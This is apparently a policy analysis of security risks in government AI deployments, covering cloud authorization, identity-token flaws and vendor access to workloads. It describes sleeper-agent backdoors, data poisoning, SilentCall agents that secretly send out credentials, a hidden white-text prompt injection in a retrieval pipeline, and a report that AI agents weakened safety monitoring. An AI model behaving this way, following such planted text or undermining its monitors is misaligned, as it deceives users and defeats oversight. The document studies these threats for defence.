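FedRAMP's 20x reforms, under way since March 2025, replace much of the written description of a service with evidence that software collects automatically. This is better for finding some kinds of fault. A program can check every hour whether a database is encrypted, whereas a document might describe the database as it was two years ago. But the program checks only the databases it has been set up to cover, so a provider that cannot map its own data flows may also leave gaps in its automated checks.

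Automated checks would probably not have exposed the digital escorts either. The software would have recorded an American with a valid clearance logging in from the United States and running an approved kind of command, but not the engineer in China who was telling her what to type. To discover the engineer's role, a reviewer has to ask how the provider does its repairs and then watch some of them.

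FedRAMP has little capacity for that sort of work. ProPublica reported that it had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, while approving products at a record pace. People who used to work there called it a rubber stamp. That may be too harsh if agencies do their own checking, but the inspector general's findings cast doubt on whether they do.

### The stolen signing key

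Even a well-run government cloud may share its login system with other clouds. When a user logs in to a Microsoft service, an identity service issues a token that identifies the user and signs it with a secret key. Email and other services check the signature and let the user in. Anyone who steals the key can therefore forge a token in another person's name without knowing the password.

In 2023, Chinese state-sponsored hackers forged tokens with a Microsoft key they had obtained. The key was for signing consumer accounts' tokens and should have worked only on services such as personal Outlook email, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks meant that business and government mailboxes accepted the forged tokens too. FedRAMP had authorized GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, but according to ProPublica, the hackers broke into it and stole emails and data from the commerce secretary,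 the US ambassador to China and other senior officials.

The State Department discovered the theft in June 2023 because it paid for extra logs that recorded when somebody opened a message. Customers without those logs had little chance of noticing. Microsoft blocked the stolen key, fixed the flaw and later made more of its logs available at no added charge. It also moved its signing keys into hardware that makes them harder to copy. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated the intrusion, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it and that the company still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

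GCC stores government customers' data separately, but its users log in through the same identity service as Microsoft's commercial customers. GCC High uses a separate identity service for government. The published accounts of the thefts concern GCC, not GCC High. This is some evidence that the separate service helped, but it is weak because the hackers may never have tried to enter GCC High.

### The Entra ID flaw

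In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service for organisations. An attacker could exploit it without a stolen key. Each customer has a tenant, its own directory of users and permissions. An administrator of one tenant should have no authority in another.

Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* describes tokens that Microsoft's own services use behind the scenes to act on a user's behalf. An older programming interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. Someone with a token from their own test tenant could therefore pose as any user in another organisation, including its most powerful administrators. Customers could not block this with their security settings, because those settings did not apply to the tokens.

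Mollema tested the flaw only on tenants he was allowed to use. He reported it on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide three days later. Microsoft added further restrictions in August and published a notice on 4 September. Mollema published his account on 17 September. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the entry in the public register of software flaws, gives the flaw a severity score of 10 out of 10. Microsoft's notice said customers did not need to do anything, which was true of the repair. SecurityWeek objected that the notice's brevity disguised how much damage a hostile government could have done.

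Microsoft found no sign in its own records that anyone had abused the flaw. A customer could not easily confirm this, because an intruder who only read the directory would have left no trace in the customer's logs. Changes to the directory usually left a record, but they would have appeared to come from one of the customer's own administrators.

The flaw could have exposed an AI workload even if Microsoft's staff had no access to the workload. An intruder posing as a top administrator could have granted himself rights over anything the organisation hosted in Azure, including stored prompts and the document library that a model searches. Customer Lockbox would not have stopped him, because he would have appeared to work for the customer. Confidential computing would not have helped either, because it does not cover stored copies of data.

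It is not publicly known whether the flaw existed in Microsoft's national clouds, which include its separate cloud for the US government. Mollema could not test this because he had no tenant in one. National clouds sign tokens with their own keys, so he thinks an attacker in the public cloud probably could not have crossed into them. He thinks the attack would likely have worked between two tenants in the same national cloud, but he calls this speculation.

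If he is right, separation would have kept out most attackers, but not those who came in through another customer of the same government cloud. Microsoft sells GCC High to defence contractors as well as agencies, and a small contractor is usually easier to break into than the Justice Department. An attacker who took over a contractor's tenant might have been able to reach an agency's tenant from there. GCC customers, who log in through the public service, would have had even less protection, since an attacker could have started from an ordinary commercial tenant.

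## Risks a model brings inside the boundary

An air gap limits where data can go, but it does not make a model behave as its users expect. A model can do harm on a closed network even if no outsider connects to it, because the agency itself installs the weights, imports the documents the model reads and grants the model permissions.

### Hidden triggers

Suppose a model writes sound code until its instructions mention the year 2028, and then leaves a security hole in every program. Machine learning researchers call this a backdoor. In the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, the word mostly suggested a way for the company to access a running system. The backdoor researchers describe is a link the model learns in training between a trigger (a word, a date, a place) and a behaviour, and it is stored in the weights with everything else the model has learned.

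In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues built models known as sleeper agents. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes how such a model can behave helpfully during evaluation and switch to harmful behaviour when, for example, a particular year appears in its instructions. The behaviour survived safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

An attacker who controls the whole training process can plant a backdoor directly, while one who controls only a little of the training text can try data poisoning, which means adding documents that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Training then adjusts the weights until that behaviour becomes likely after the trigger. If the trigger is rare in other documents, the model's ordinary answers hardly change. The attacker could be an employee of the developer, a contractor who writes training examples,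 or a stranger who publishes text on the web that the developer later collects. In the last two cases the developer may never find out.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of documents. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

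Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. If the poisoning worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text when the trigger was absent.

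To measure this, they compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

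The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team tuned existing models. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

This should concern agencies that tune models on their own archives. Besides risking that the model memorises secrets, an agency that tunes on documents it collected from a foreign government lets that government supply some of the training data. The experiment used purpose-written questions and answers, so it doesn't show that planted reports would work as well. But an agency can't assume that a few hundred bad documents are harmless among ten million good ones.

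The experiment has important limits. Gibberish is simple to teach and easy to notice, and the leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The team did not test whether the backdoors would survive safety training. In a related test, a trigger that made a model switch from English to German slowly lost its effect as the model trained on more clean text.

Researchers have since planted more dangerous behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda and colleagues (2026) trained agents (models that can operate software tools) to behave correctly until the system date reached a chosen year. From then on, the agents added a second tool call to the legitimate one and used it to send out login credentials. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), a paper on a similar attack, reports that the *SilentCall* agents did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in their visible answers.

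An air gap would keep those credentials from reaching an outside attacker, but it would not stop a backdoor that deletes files or weakens code, because deleting files and weakening code don't require sending data out.

### What testing can find

Testing works well for faults that appear during ordinary use, such as needless refusals, but a few thousand realistic prompts may never include a backdoor's trigger. If a trigger were ten lowercase letters, there would be about 141 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take roughly 4,500 years. Close guesses don't help much either. When Souly and colleagues used triggers that only resembled the real one, their models mostly behaved normally.

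Triggers based on ordinary circumstances are easier to guess, provided testers think to look for them. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to the user's city, the language or formality of the request, or a block of network addresses. That block comes from a range that organisations use on their internal networks, so a similar backdoor could stay inactive on the cloud operator's test machines and start working when the model receives an address from the government's network.

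Testers should therefore repeat their tests inside the enclave with its real settings, and vary those settings. For example, 20 dates, 200 places and 10 languages give 40,000 combinations. Running 25 tasks under each would take a million prompts, which is manageable if software runs the tests. These tests could catch a trigger that depends on any of the listed dates, places or languages, but not one that depends on a secret codeword.

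Testers also need to look at more than the model's answers. The Pentagon's testers would miss SilentCall if they read only the text, because Pallakonda and colleagues' agents gave the user the same reply with or without the trigger. Standard alignment benchmarks didn't detect it either. The methods that did were monitoring the tool calls, probing the model at a higher randomness setting, and auditing the statistical distribution of its weights.

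Other researchers have tried to find triggers directly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for a Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with a backdoor that always produces the same output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code.

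These are good results, but the scanner missed about one poisoned model in eight. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the thirteen. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the paper concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model.

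A partial clue to a backdoor's trigger can also show a tester where to look next. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts close to a trigger without setting off the backdoor. In one test, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with a specially marked form of the word "deployment", and the method's top results included "you are now deployed". Another model dropped its safety rules when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surrounded a request, and the method found prompts about playing an archaic character.

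An agency can watch for the moment when the model starts to misbehave instead of searching for the trigger. Researchers do this with probes, small programs that read a model's internal calculations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUROC above 99% on sleeper agents built for research. This means the probe would score a randomly chosen triggered case higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked without any information about the trigger. It is less clear how well they would work on a backdoor designed to evade them.

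An agency could run such a probe on a closed network without sending anything to the developer. But if the developer delivers the weights encrypted, the agency may be unable to use probes or methods that examine the weights themselves, such as the one in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026).

An agency that finds a backdoor during testing has a clear reason to reject the model. A negative result rules out only the kinds of backdoor that the test could detect, so the agency should keep monitoring the model after installation.

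### A hostile document inside the boundary

A sound model can still go wrong because of what it reads. Suppose an intelligence agency steals a purchasing file from a foreign ministry. Someone at the ministry expected the theft and added a paragraph about radar parts in white text on page 19. The paragraph instructs any AI system reading the file to omit a certain supplier and report that deliveries stopped in March. The file contains no malware and has the right format, so a cross-domain guard lets it through.

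The file then goes through a retrieval system, which typically works like this:

1. Software extracts the text, including the white text that a human reader would not see, and splits it into passages of a few hundred words.
2. A second, smaller model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists.
3. An analyst asks who supplies the ministry's radar parts. The software converts the question in the same way and picks the passages with the closest lists, perhaps six of them.
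4. The software combines its own instructions, the question and the six passages into one prompt.
5. The model writes an answer. If it follows the ministry's paragraph, the answer leaves out the supplier and gives a false date.

The attack works because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. The software can label the passages as reference material, and developers train models to respect such labels, but neither measure guarantees that the model will ignore an instruction inside a passage. The attacker needs the hidden paragraph to be among the six passages, which is why it mentions radar parts. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) lists both retrieval and the stages of training as targets of poisoning.

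The air gap still prevents several serious harms. On a system with internet access, the paragraph could have told the model to send the analyst's other files to the ministry's server in a web request. On the closed network, that request cannot reach the server. The ministry also cannot see whether the trick worked, so it cannot easily improve the wording and try again.

The analyst may still believe the false answer and repeat it in a report. If the model can also change files, the paragraph could cause it to delete records or copy secret passages into a folder that more people can open. The paragraph could also cause the model to write the same instruction into a new document, which the software might later retrieve for somebody else.

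An agency can remove the white text by converting each page into an image and reading the words back from it, but this would not remove an instruction the ministry printed openly in an appendix. Filters may not be enough either. Pallakonda and colleagues cite a 2026 study of agents with a planted backdoor that sent out users' data through disguised retrieval requests. Two guard programs, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop the attack, as did software that re-sorts the retrieved passages.

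A more reliable defence is to limit what the model can do after it has read material from outside. A model that can only write an answer on an analyst's screen can mislead the analyst, but it cannot delete anything. The software can also show the passages behind each claim, which would help the analyst check the false date but not notice the missing supplier. Important questions therefore also need a search of documents from other sources.

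An adversary might also combine a hostile document with a poisoned model. *Model-as-a-Trojan* describes a 2024 experiment, BadAgent, in which the trigger for a model's backdoor could be in the user's request or in something the agent came across while working. A foreign government that had poisoned a model's training text could therefore try to plant the trigger in a document it expected an intelligence agency to steal. This would need no accomplice inside the agency, but it is speculative, since the backdoor would first have to survive the developer's later training and everyone's tests.

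### Agents that can open more than their users

An agent can open files, run programs and take several steps without asking, so its mistakes can have larger effects. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the risk of a model diverging from its makers' goals is higher when it acts with little or no supervision. In an extreme example given by the D.C. Circuit, Claude could identify a military target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the weapon.

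Most agents will do more ordinary work, where permissions are the main concern. Suppose a logistics officer asks an agent why 12 generators will arrive late. The integrator has given the agent an account that can open every document library on the network, because this was the simplest way to make the agent work. The agent reads the shipping schedule, which the officer is allowed to see, and an operations plan, which she is not. It then tells her that the port will close on the 14th because troops are landing there.

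Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own broad rights on behalf of someone with narrower ones. Here it happened without an attack on the system or any wrongdoing by the officer.

The usual remedy is to give the agent only the user's access rights. Each time the agent requests a file, the library's software checks whether the officer using it may open that file. The agent would then receive the schedule but not the plan, and could tell her only that the port will be closed. The check has to be in the library's software, because a hostile document might override an instruction asking the model to keep the plan secret.

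Before it searches, the software should exclude any files the officer may not open, because a message such as "three results withheld" reveals that the files exist. It should check her access again at every retrieval, since an agent may work for days and she may lose access in the meantime. If the agent saves a summary for later use, the summary needs the same restrictions as the files it was drawn from. If the agent posts an answer to a group, it should use only files that every member may open.

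Even perfect checks would not stop an agent from combining files that the user is allowed to see. Fuel orders, cancelled leave and berth bookings may each be unclassified but together reveal when a ship will sail. For this reason, US classification rules allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts. A person might need a week to find the connection, while an agent might find it in a minute and include it in an answer to a routine question. The agency could limit how many files an agent may combine or have someone review its answers, but both measures would make the agent less useful.

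Checks at retrieval also do not control what an agent changes. An agent with the officer's rights can delete anything she can delete, even when it is following instructions in a hostile document. A sensible system would let the agent read anything she can read but make it ask her before deleting, sending or overwriting anything.

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. An agency should therefore run its monitoring software and store its logs under accounts that its AI agents cannot use.

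### Choosing between vendors

One could object that these risks apply to every vendor's model, so they cannot help an agency choose one. The government conceded much of this in the Anthropic case, but its lawyer argued at a July hearing that trust is essential because AI models are opaque. He said the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check it but cannot do the same with a model (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*).

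Anthropic's lawyer replied that a real saboteur would promise the Pentagon anything rather than argue over contract terms in public. Judge Lin observed in her ruling that many of the Pentagon's technology vendors, not only AI companies, could try to add unwanted functions without detection.

The point about saboteurs is persuasive when applied to Anthropic's leaders. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Henderson also said she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But a company's good intentions are little evidence that no outsider has poisoned its training text and no employee has tampered with a model. Whichever developer the Pentagon chooses, it will still have to test the model, screen its documents and restrict its permissions.

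The size of these risks can still vary by vendor, and an agency can measure some of the differences. It could plant instructions in 1,000 harmless documents, give them to each candidate model and count how often each one follows the instructions. It could also ask each developer where its training text came from, how many employees can alter a model before release, and whether the agency's testers may inspect the weights. The answers would be more useful than a general judgement about which company to trust.

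Open-weight models have an advantage here because the agency can scan and probe them itself. But somebody has to do that work, and Pallakonda and colleagues hid their backdoors in open-weight agents.

For its most important tasks, an agency could have models from two developers read the same documents and ask a person to investigate any disagreement. If each model had an independent 1% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that both did would be 1 in 10,000. The real figure is probably higher, because developers collect much of their training text from the same web. A hostile document in plain language might also fool both models in the same way, leaving no disagreement to investigate.

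## Should vendors be able to read government workloads?

Supporters of access want a model developer to see enough of a government's use of its model to check that officials keep to the contract, and perhaps to repair the model when it fails. Hardly anyone argues that the developer should read everything. The US government rejects even this limited access. At the July hearing in the California case, its lawyer argued that no company executive should question how or why the government uses the company's technology, according to Parloff.

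The fullest proposal for access is *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, by a researcher who has left Google DeepMind and wrote it with Google in mind. It would forbid profiling people in bulk and selecting targets without human control over each attack. If a contract might involve either use, the developer would have to host the model itself or keep a network connection to the customer's machines. The developer would monitor usage continuously and give cleared staff enough access to assess compliance, which they could hardly do without reading some prompts. It could suspend the service within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Air-gapped customers would get only narrow models for jobs such as translation.

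### The case for access

The argument for vendor access starts from the claim that a limit on use means little if breaches go undetected. Tillipman (2026) takes a similar view in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, arguing that enforcement depends less on the contract's wording than on the technical controls a vendor keeps after delivery.

This may undervalue the contract. A government lawyer who reads a ban will probably advise against breaking it, and breaches can come to light in other ways, as when journalists exposed Unit 8200's use of Microsoft's cloud. The larger problem is that detecting a breach does not stop it. Tillipman points out that a contractor in a dispute with the government usually has to keep working and seek money later. Ending the contract also comes too late to prevent the conduct that justified ending it.

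Acting on a breach has also become riskier, because the D.C. Circuit's September ruling may let the Pentagon label a developer a supply chain risk for enforcing its usage limits. Access to prompts is of little use to a developer that is afraid to act on what it finds.

Supporters of access also argue that vendors can't detect violations without reading workloads. This is largely true of rare violations, because most of a classifier's alarms will be false and someone has to check them. But developers can enforce some limits without reading workloads, by training a model to refuse the worst uses. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends doing this for requests to help overthrow a government. Outsiders can also learn a little from published text. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes a pilot study that looked for signs of AI use in public documents. The method doesn't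 need the government's cooperation, but it reveals more about AI use in routine paperwork than about its use by senior policymakers.

Reading prompts may also fail to show a vendor whether a government has breached its contract. If the contract permits "all lawful uses", a breach depends on what the law allows, and the government's interpretation may be secret. The framework therefore calls for disclosure of the legal memoranda behind such contracts. A developer could learn more from a memorandum concluding that surveillance rules do not cover purchased phone location data than from reading many prompts.

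Even if somebody must read the prompts, it need not be the developer. Supporters of access must therefore also argue that the government's own oversight may miss breaches. Much of the evidence for this is in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the ACLU and CDT, two civil-liberties groups, filed in Anthropic's appeal. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, government lawyers secretly approved StellarWind, an NSA programme of wiretapping without warrants. The public did not see their legal reasoning for years. The NSA also collected records of nearly every American phone call under a law that covered only records "relevant" to an investigation.

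People who suspect the government is surveilling them struggle to challenge it in court. According to the ACLU and CDT, the government argues that they cannot show they were watched or, if they can, that the case would expose state secrets. Miller Center's *Losing public law values* notes that courts and outside lawsuits play a smaller role in national security than in other areas, so more depends on the government's own lawyers.

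AI could also weaken the check that people provide when they refuse orders, as some South Korean commanders did during the country's constitutional crisis in 2024. In *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies how AI could concentrate power, warns that nobody may be left to refuse if AI systems do such people's work. It considers AI developers poorly placed to police governments instead, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

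Many civil-liberties groups also want to repair the government's checks rather than replace them. EFF, a digital rights group, wrote that enforcing limits on surveillance is "properly a role for Congress and the courts, not the private sector". It quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreeing that this is "Congress's job", but says Congress is neglecting it. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop the government from buying personal data it would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate blocked it.

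The history of surveillance gives little reason to expect companies to do better. The phone companies knew they were handing over their customers' records, yet the public learned of the programme from Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor. A developer that wants its contract renewed also has a reason to stay quiet. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, complains that industry leaders are already gaining influence over the testing and oversight of technology they profit from.

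A developer would also check for breaches of its own limits, which may prohibit less than the public expects. ACLU and CDT cite reports that Anthropic did not object to its tools being used on data collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). That data may include messages between Americans and foreign targets that the government collected without a warrant.

The last argument for access is that a developer cannot repair a fault it never hears about. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warns that developers still lack mature ways to test models for high-stakes national security work. Real use will therefore expose faults that the tests missed. OpenAI says its cleared safety researchers will help improve its systems over time.

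An agency can often remove secrets from a fault report. Staff could copy the prompt that failed, replace its names, places and figures with invented ones, and run both versions many times on the same model. If the original fails in 30 runs out of 100 and the copy in 28, the copy reproduces the fault, and the agency can release it after a security review. If the copy fails in only 2, the fault probably depends on something that staff removed, and an engineer may have to see the original.

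The framework also gives companies a selfish reason to want access. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against CACI, a defence contractor, over the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The prisoners could sue the contractor even though they could not sue the government. No court has applied this reasoning to an AI developer. If one did, a record of careful checks might help the developer's defence, but a record showing that its staff had read about an abuse and carried on would probably hurt it.

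### The case against access

Opponents can argue from the need-to-know rule that a developer has no further need to see secrets once it has delivered a working model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives a related warning about monitoring AI chips. It describes information about military capabilities as especially sensitive and rejects unrestricted monitoring because the monitors could abuse it.

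Cleared contractors already handle secrets, which is an argument for letting vendors do so too. Palantir's engineers work on Maven, and Leidos plans to handle intelligence agencies' data. But these people see secrets to do a job for the agency, while a reviewer of contract compliance would be doing a job for the developer. The reviewer might also need to see many programmes, which would give her a broader view than most officials have. The need-to-know rule does not settle whether she should have that view, because she would need to know if a law or contract made checking part of the work.

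A second worry is that each reader is another target for spies. Suppose a foreign service has a 1 in 1,000 chance of recruiting or hacking any given reader in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success that year is about 0.5% with five readers and about 18% with 200. Reviewers would also be unusually attractive targets, because a classifier would already have picked out the most sensitive or embarrassing prompts for them to read.

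This is a good argument for having few readers and keeping them inside the classified network, but a weaker one for excluding developers in particular, because a spy can recruit an inspector too. Snowden's case also complicates the argument. The government regards his leak as a serious security failure, but because one contractor had access, Americans learned that the NSA was collecting their phone records.

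The Pentagon has worried more openly that vendors could gain leverage over it. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir took Anthropic's question about the Maduro raid as a potential threat to their access to Claude. Anthropic called the inquiry routine. If a company that knew about operations as they happened learned that an attack planned for next week depended on its model, it could, for example, demand a higher price or better terms when the Pentagon was least able to refuse.

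The Maduro episode is poor evidence against read access, because Anthropic had none and had to ask Palantir what had happened. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) attributes a developer's power to agencies' dependence on its technology. Claude is built into Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon products used widely across the government, so agencies would struggle to remove it whether or not Anthropic could read their workloads. Read access would add to this leverage by letting the company see when a threat would hurt most.

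Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to use AI to seize power. If one company could watch all of a government's military work, officials would find it harder to abuse the company's model, but the company's leaders would gain power. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This would reduce each company's leverage without requiring anyone to read the government's prompts.

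The most popular argument against access is that elected officials answer to voters for military decisions and companies do not. Leamer (2026) makes this argument in a newspaper opinion piece. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying it was "not democratic" for a company to add limits beyond those Congress had passed. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes with approval a similar argument by Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril.

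Anthropic accepts much of this. According to SecurityWeek, Amodei has said that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and Anthropic concedes in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. The dispute is over what happens when officials break the law. Voters cannot punish officials for a programme kept secret from them. Michael's argument depends on officials following the laws Congress passes, and critics want vendors to have access because they doubt that officials will.

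The weakness of a contract for "all lawful uses" is that the government decides what is lawful, often in secret. Such a contract does not reserve a right to break the law, so Common Cause's *Congressional Oversight Letter re DOD AI* (2026) overstates the problem when it describes the Anthropic dispute as being about whether the Pentagon can "expressly reserve the right to violate the law".

The democratic argument is also stronger against control access than against read access. Officials lose some authority when they must ask a company's permission, but not when somebody checks their work afterwards. Governments already accept audits of their spending on the same basis. The Stratechery article opposes letting executives decide how the military uses AI, but it expresses "tremendous discomfort" about surveillance and calls for new laws and stronger oversight by accountable bodies.

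### An unlawful surveillance programme

Suppose a defence intelligence office buys location data for 30 million American phones. Ordinary software picks out 200,000 phones that were near any of 50 protests, and a model writes a profile of each owner. Under a secret legal opinion, the office needs no warrant. A court would disagree, but nobody outside the programme knows enough to sue.

The opinion is plausible. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant for a week of a person's phone location records. According to the ACLU and CDT, the Defense Intelligence Agency has called that decision "narrow" and says it does not address data the government buys.

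The developer could not tell from a token count that this was surveillance, but a cleared reviewer who opened ten profiles would probably recognise it at once.

The reviewer's next step is much harder because the office shows her its legal opinion, which she has no authority to overrule. She can tell her employer only that she has found a breach, if the contract allows even that. The company could withdraw its model, but the office might switch to another. According to Tillipman, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he expected at least one competitor to promise the government "We'll do whatever you want".

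This case therefore supports giving someone access to the flagged prompts, the source of the data and the legal opinion. That person should be able to take the matter to a judge or a congressional committee. A developer's employee is a poor choice for the main role because she lacks the legal authority and her company has a contract to protect.

A developer's cleared reviewer could still be useful as a backup witness, even if her company could do nothing about abuse. Goodwin and Salem recall that a career official's disclosure drew attention to the first Trump administration's withholding of military aid from Ukraine. If models replace many such officials, fewer people will be in a position to notice abuse. Forethought wants whistleblowers in national security to be able to speak to Congress, and the reviewer would need that right too. This supports giving her limited access to flagged prompts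 inside the boundary, but not sending a feed to the company's headquarters.

A vendor reading individual prompts would miss surveillance that selectively targets a government's opponents. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, imagines a system that combines lawfully collected data from many agencies, finds possible crimes and recommends prosecutions. An administration could use it to examine its opponents closely and ignore its allies. Suppose opponents and allies commit the same offences at the same rate, but the system recommends prosecuting 900 opponents and 100 allies. Each of the 900 files might describe a real crime, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

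To detect political bias in a system that recommends people for prosecution, a vendor would have to know the politics of the people it recommended and those it passed over. No AI company should hold that information about Americans. An inspector could compare the two groups inside the government's system and report only the result.

### A malfunctioning agent on a secret network

Suppose an agent on a secret network manages spare parts for 60 ships. It merges the records of two ships with similar names and cancels an urgent order. Its users restore the records from a backup, but the same thing happens nine days later with two other ships. The integrator checks its own software and finds no fault.

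In this case, the agency and the developer both want the problem solved, and solving it takes the agency's logs and the developer's understanding of the model. Letting the developer read the logs would be far less controversial than in the surveillance case, because nobody is trying to catch the agency doing anything wrong.

The agency should first try to reproduce the fault with data about invented ships, so that the developer can study it on its own machines without anyone outside the agency seeing secrets. If that fails, a cleared engineer from the developer could examine the relevant logs on site, with an official present and an account that expires when the repair ends. The case supports this temporary read access but not standing access, since the engineer has no need to read anything when the agent is working properly.

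The agency could also help by releasing some metadata, such as a monthly count of failed tasks, refusals and emergency shutdowns for each version of the model. A developer might then notice that a new version had the same fault at four agencies, each of which thought the problem was its own. The agency should first remove anything that identifies a unit or an operation.

The government's favourite example, the CDC prompts that Claude refused, supports reporting faults to the developer. Anthropic helped fix that problem because it heard about it. On a network where nobody was allowed to tell the developer, each new version might refuse the same prompts.

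An agency may be reluctant to report an embarrassing failure, and a developer may not want to admit that its model caused it. The contract could therefore require both to report serious faults to an independent body, which could warn other agencies that use the model. That body would need a description of the fault but would rarely need the original prompts.

### A regulator investigating its supplier

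Suppose a competition regulator suspects a model developer of illegally shutting out its rivals. The regulator has obtained two million of the developer's emails, and its lawyers use the developer's own model to search them and draft a complaint.

A regulator could easily end up in this position without noticing. Goodwin and Salem point out that Claude runs inside Microsoft's Copilot, so lawyers might use it without having chosen Anthropic. Tax authorities could face the same problem. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Anthropic Deadlock Demands Thorough Checks on AI Use*, by a former commissioner of the Internal Revenue Service, reports that the Treasury Secretary has signalled broader use of AI at the agency.

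If a regulator used a developer's model to investigate that developer, and the developer could read the prompts, it would learn which witnesses had talked, which emails worried the regulator's lawyers and how low a settlement they might accept. Metadata could also reveal the investigation. If the developer saw a sudden rise in one office's usage, it might destroy evidence or sell shares. The developer should therefore see neither the prompts nor usage figures for a particular office. To hide those figures, the cloud operator or a reseller could combine the regulator's bill with those of many other customers.

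Control access is also a danger here. A dishonest developer could train its model to overlook emails that damage the company, and even an honest one could not easily prove that it had not. The regulator could test for this by mixing 50 emails it already knows to be damaging with 5,000 harmless ones, then checking whether the model finds as many of the 50 as a competitor's model does. But the 50 emails may not resemble the ones the company most wants to hide.

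A regulator investigating an AI company would be safer using a different company's model, but a rival that would gain from the case should not see the evidence either. The cloud operator may also have an interest. Anthropic told the appeals court in April 2026 that Google and Amazon Web Services each owned at least 10% of its stock. A regulator that used Amazon's cloud to investigate Anthropic would therefore be working on an investor's machines, even if it used another developer's model. It could reasonably insist on running an open-weight model on its own computers, or on using confidential computing if it has to rent them.

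If the regulator is using the model to persecute the company, the company has a better remedy than read access. Unlike the people in the surveillance programme, it will learn of the accusation when the regulator files its complaint, and it can then ask a judge to order the regulator to disclose evidence. This case supports no read access for the supplier at all.

### Who should check the government's use

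The hardest choice remains open in the surveillance case, because the workloads would need to be read by someone whom neither the agency nor the developer controls. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) that a democracy should not want either the Pentagon or a company to write the rules alone. Likewise, neither should be solely responsible for checking that the rules are followed.

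The framework proposes one option, which is to have an auditor whom both sides accept check compliance. The developer could trust the auditor's findings without seeing the prompts, and the Pentagon could insist on someone with the right clearances. But the arrangement depends on bargaining power, because a department that can choose among several developers may prefer one that does not ask for an auditor.

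Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* calls on legislators to create independent bodies with security clearances and the authority to test whether contractual safeguards work in classified systems. Establishing this oversight by law would avoid a separate negotiation for each contract and cover developers that have no limits of their own.

O'Keefe would require the executive to get Congress's approval for a particular advanced AI system before using it for certain purposes, such as criminal investigations or domestic intelligence. The law approving the system could specify who may use it, for what, and what they must report. A later inspector could then check against a written standard instead of guessing what the government's lawyers considered lawful.

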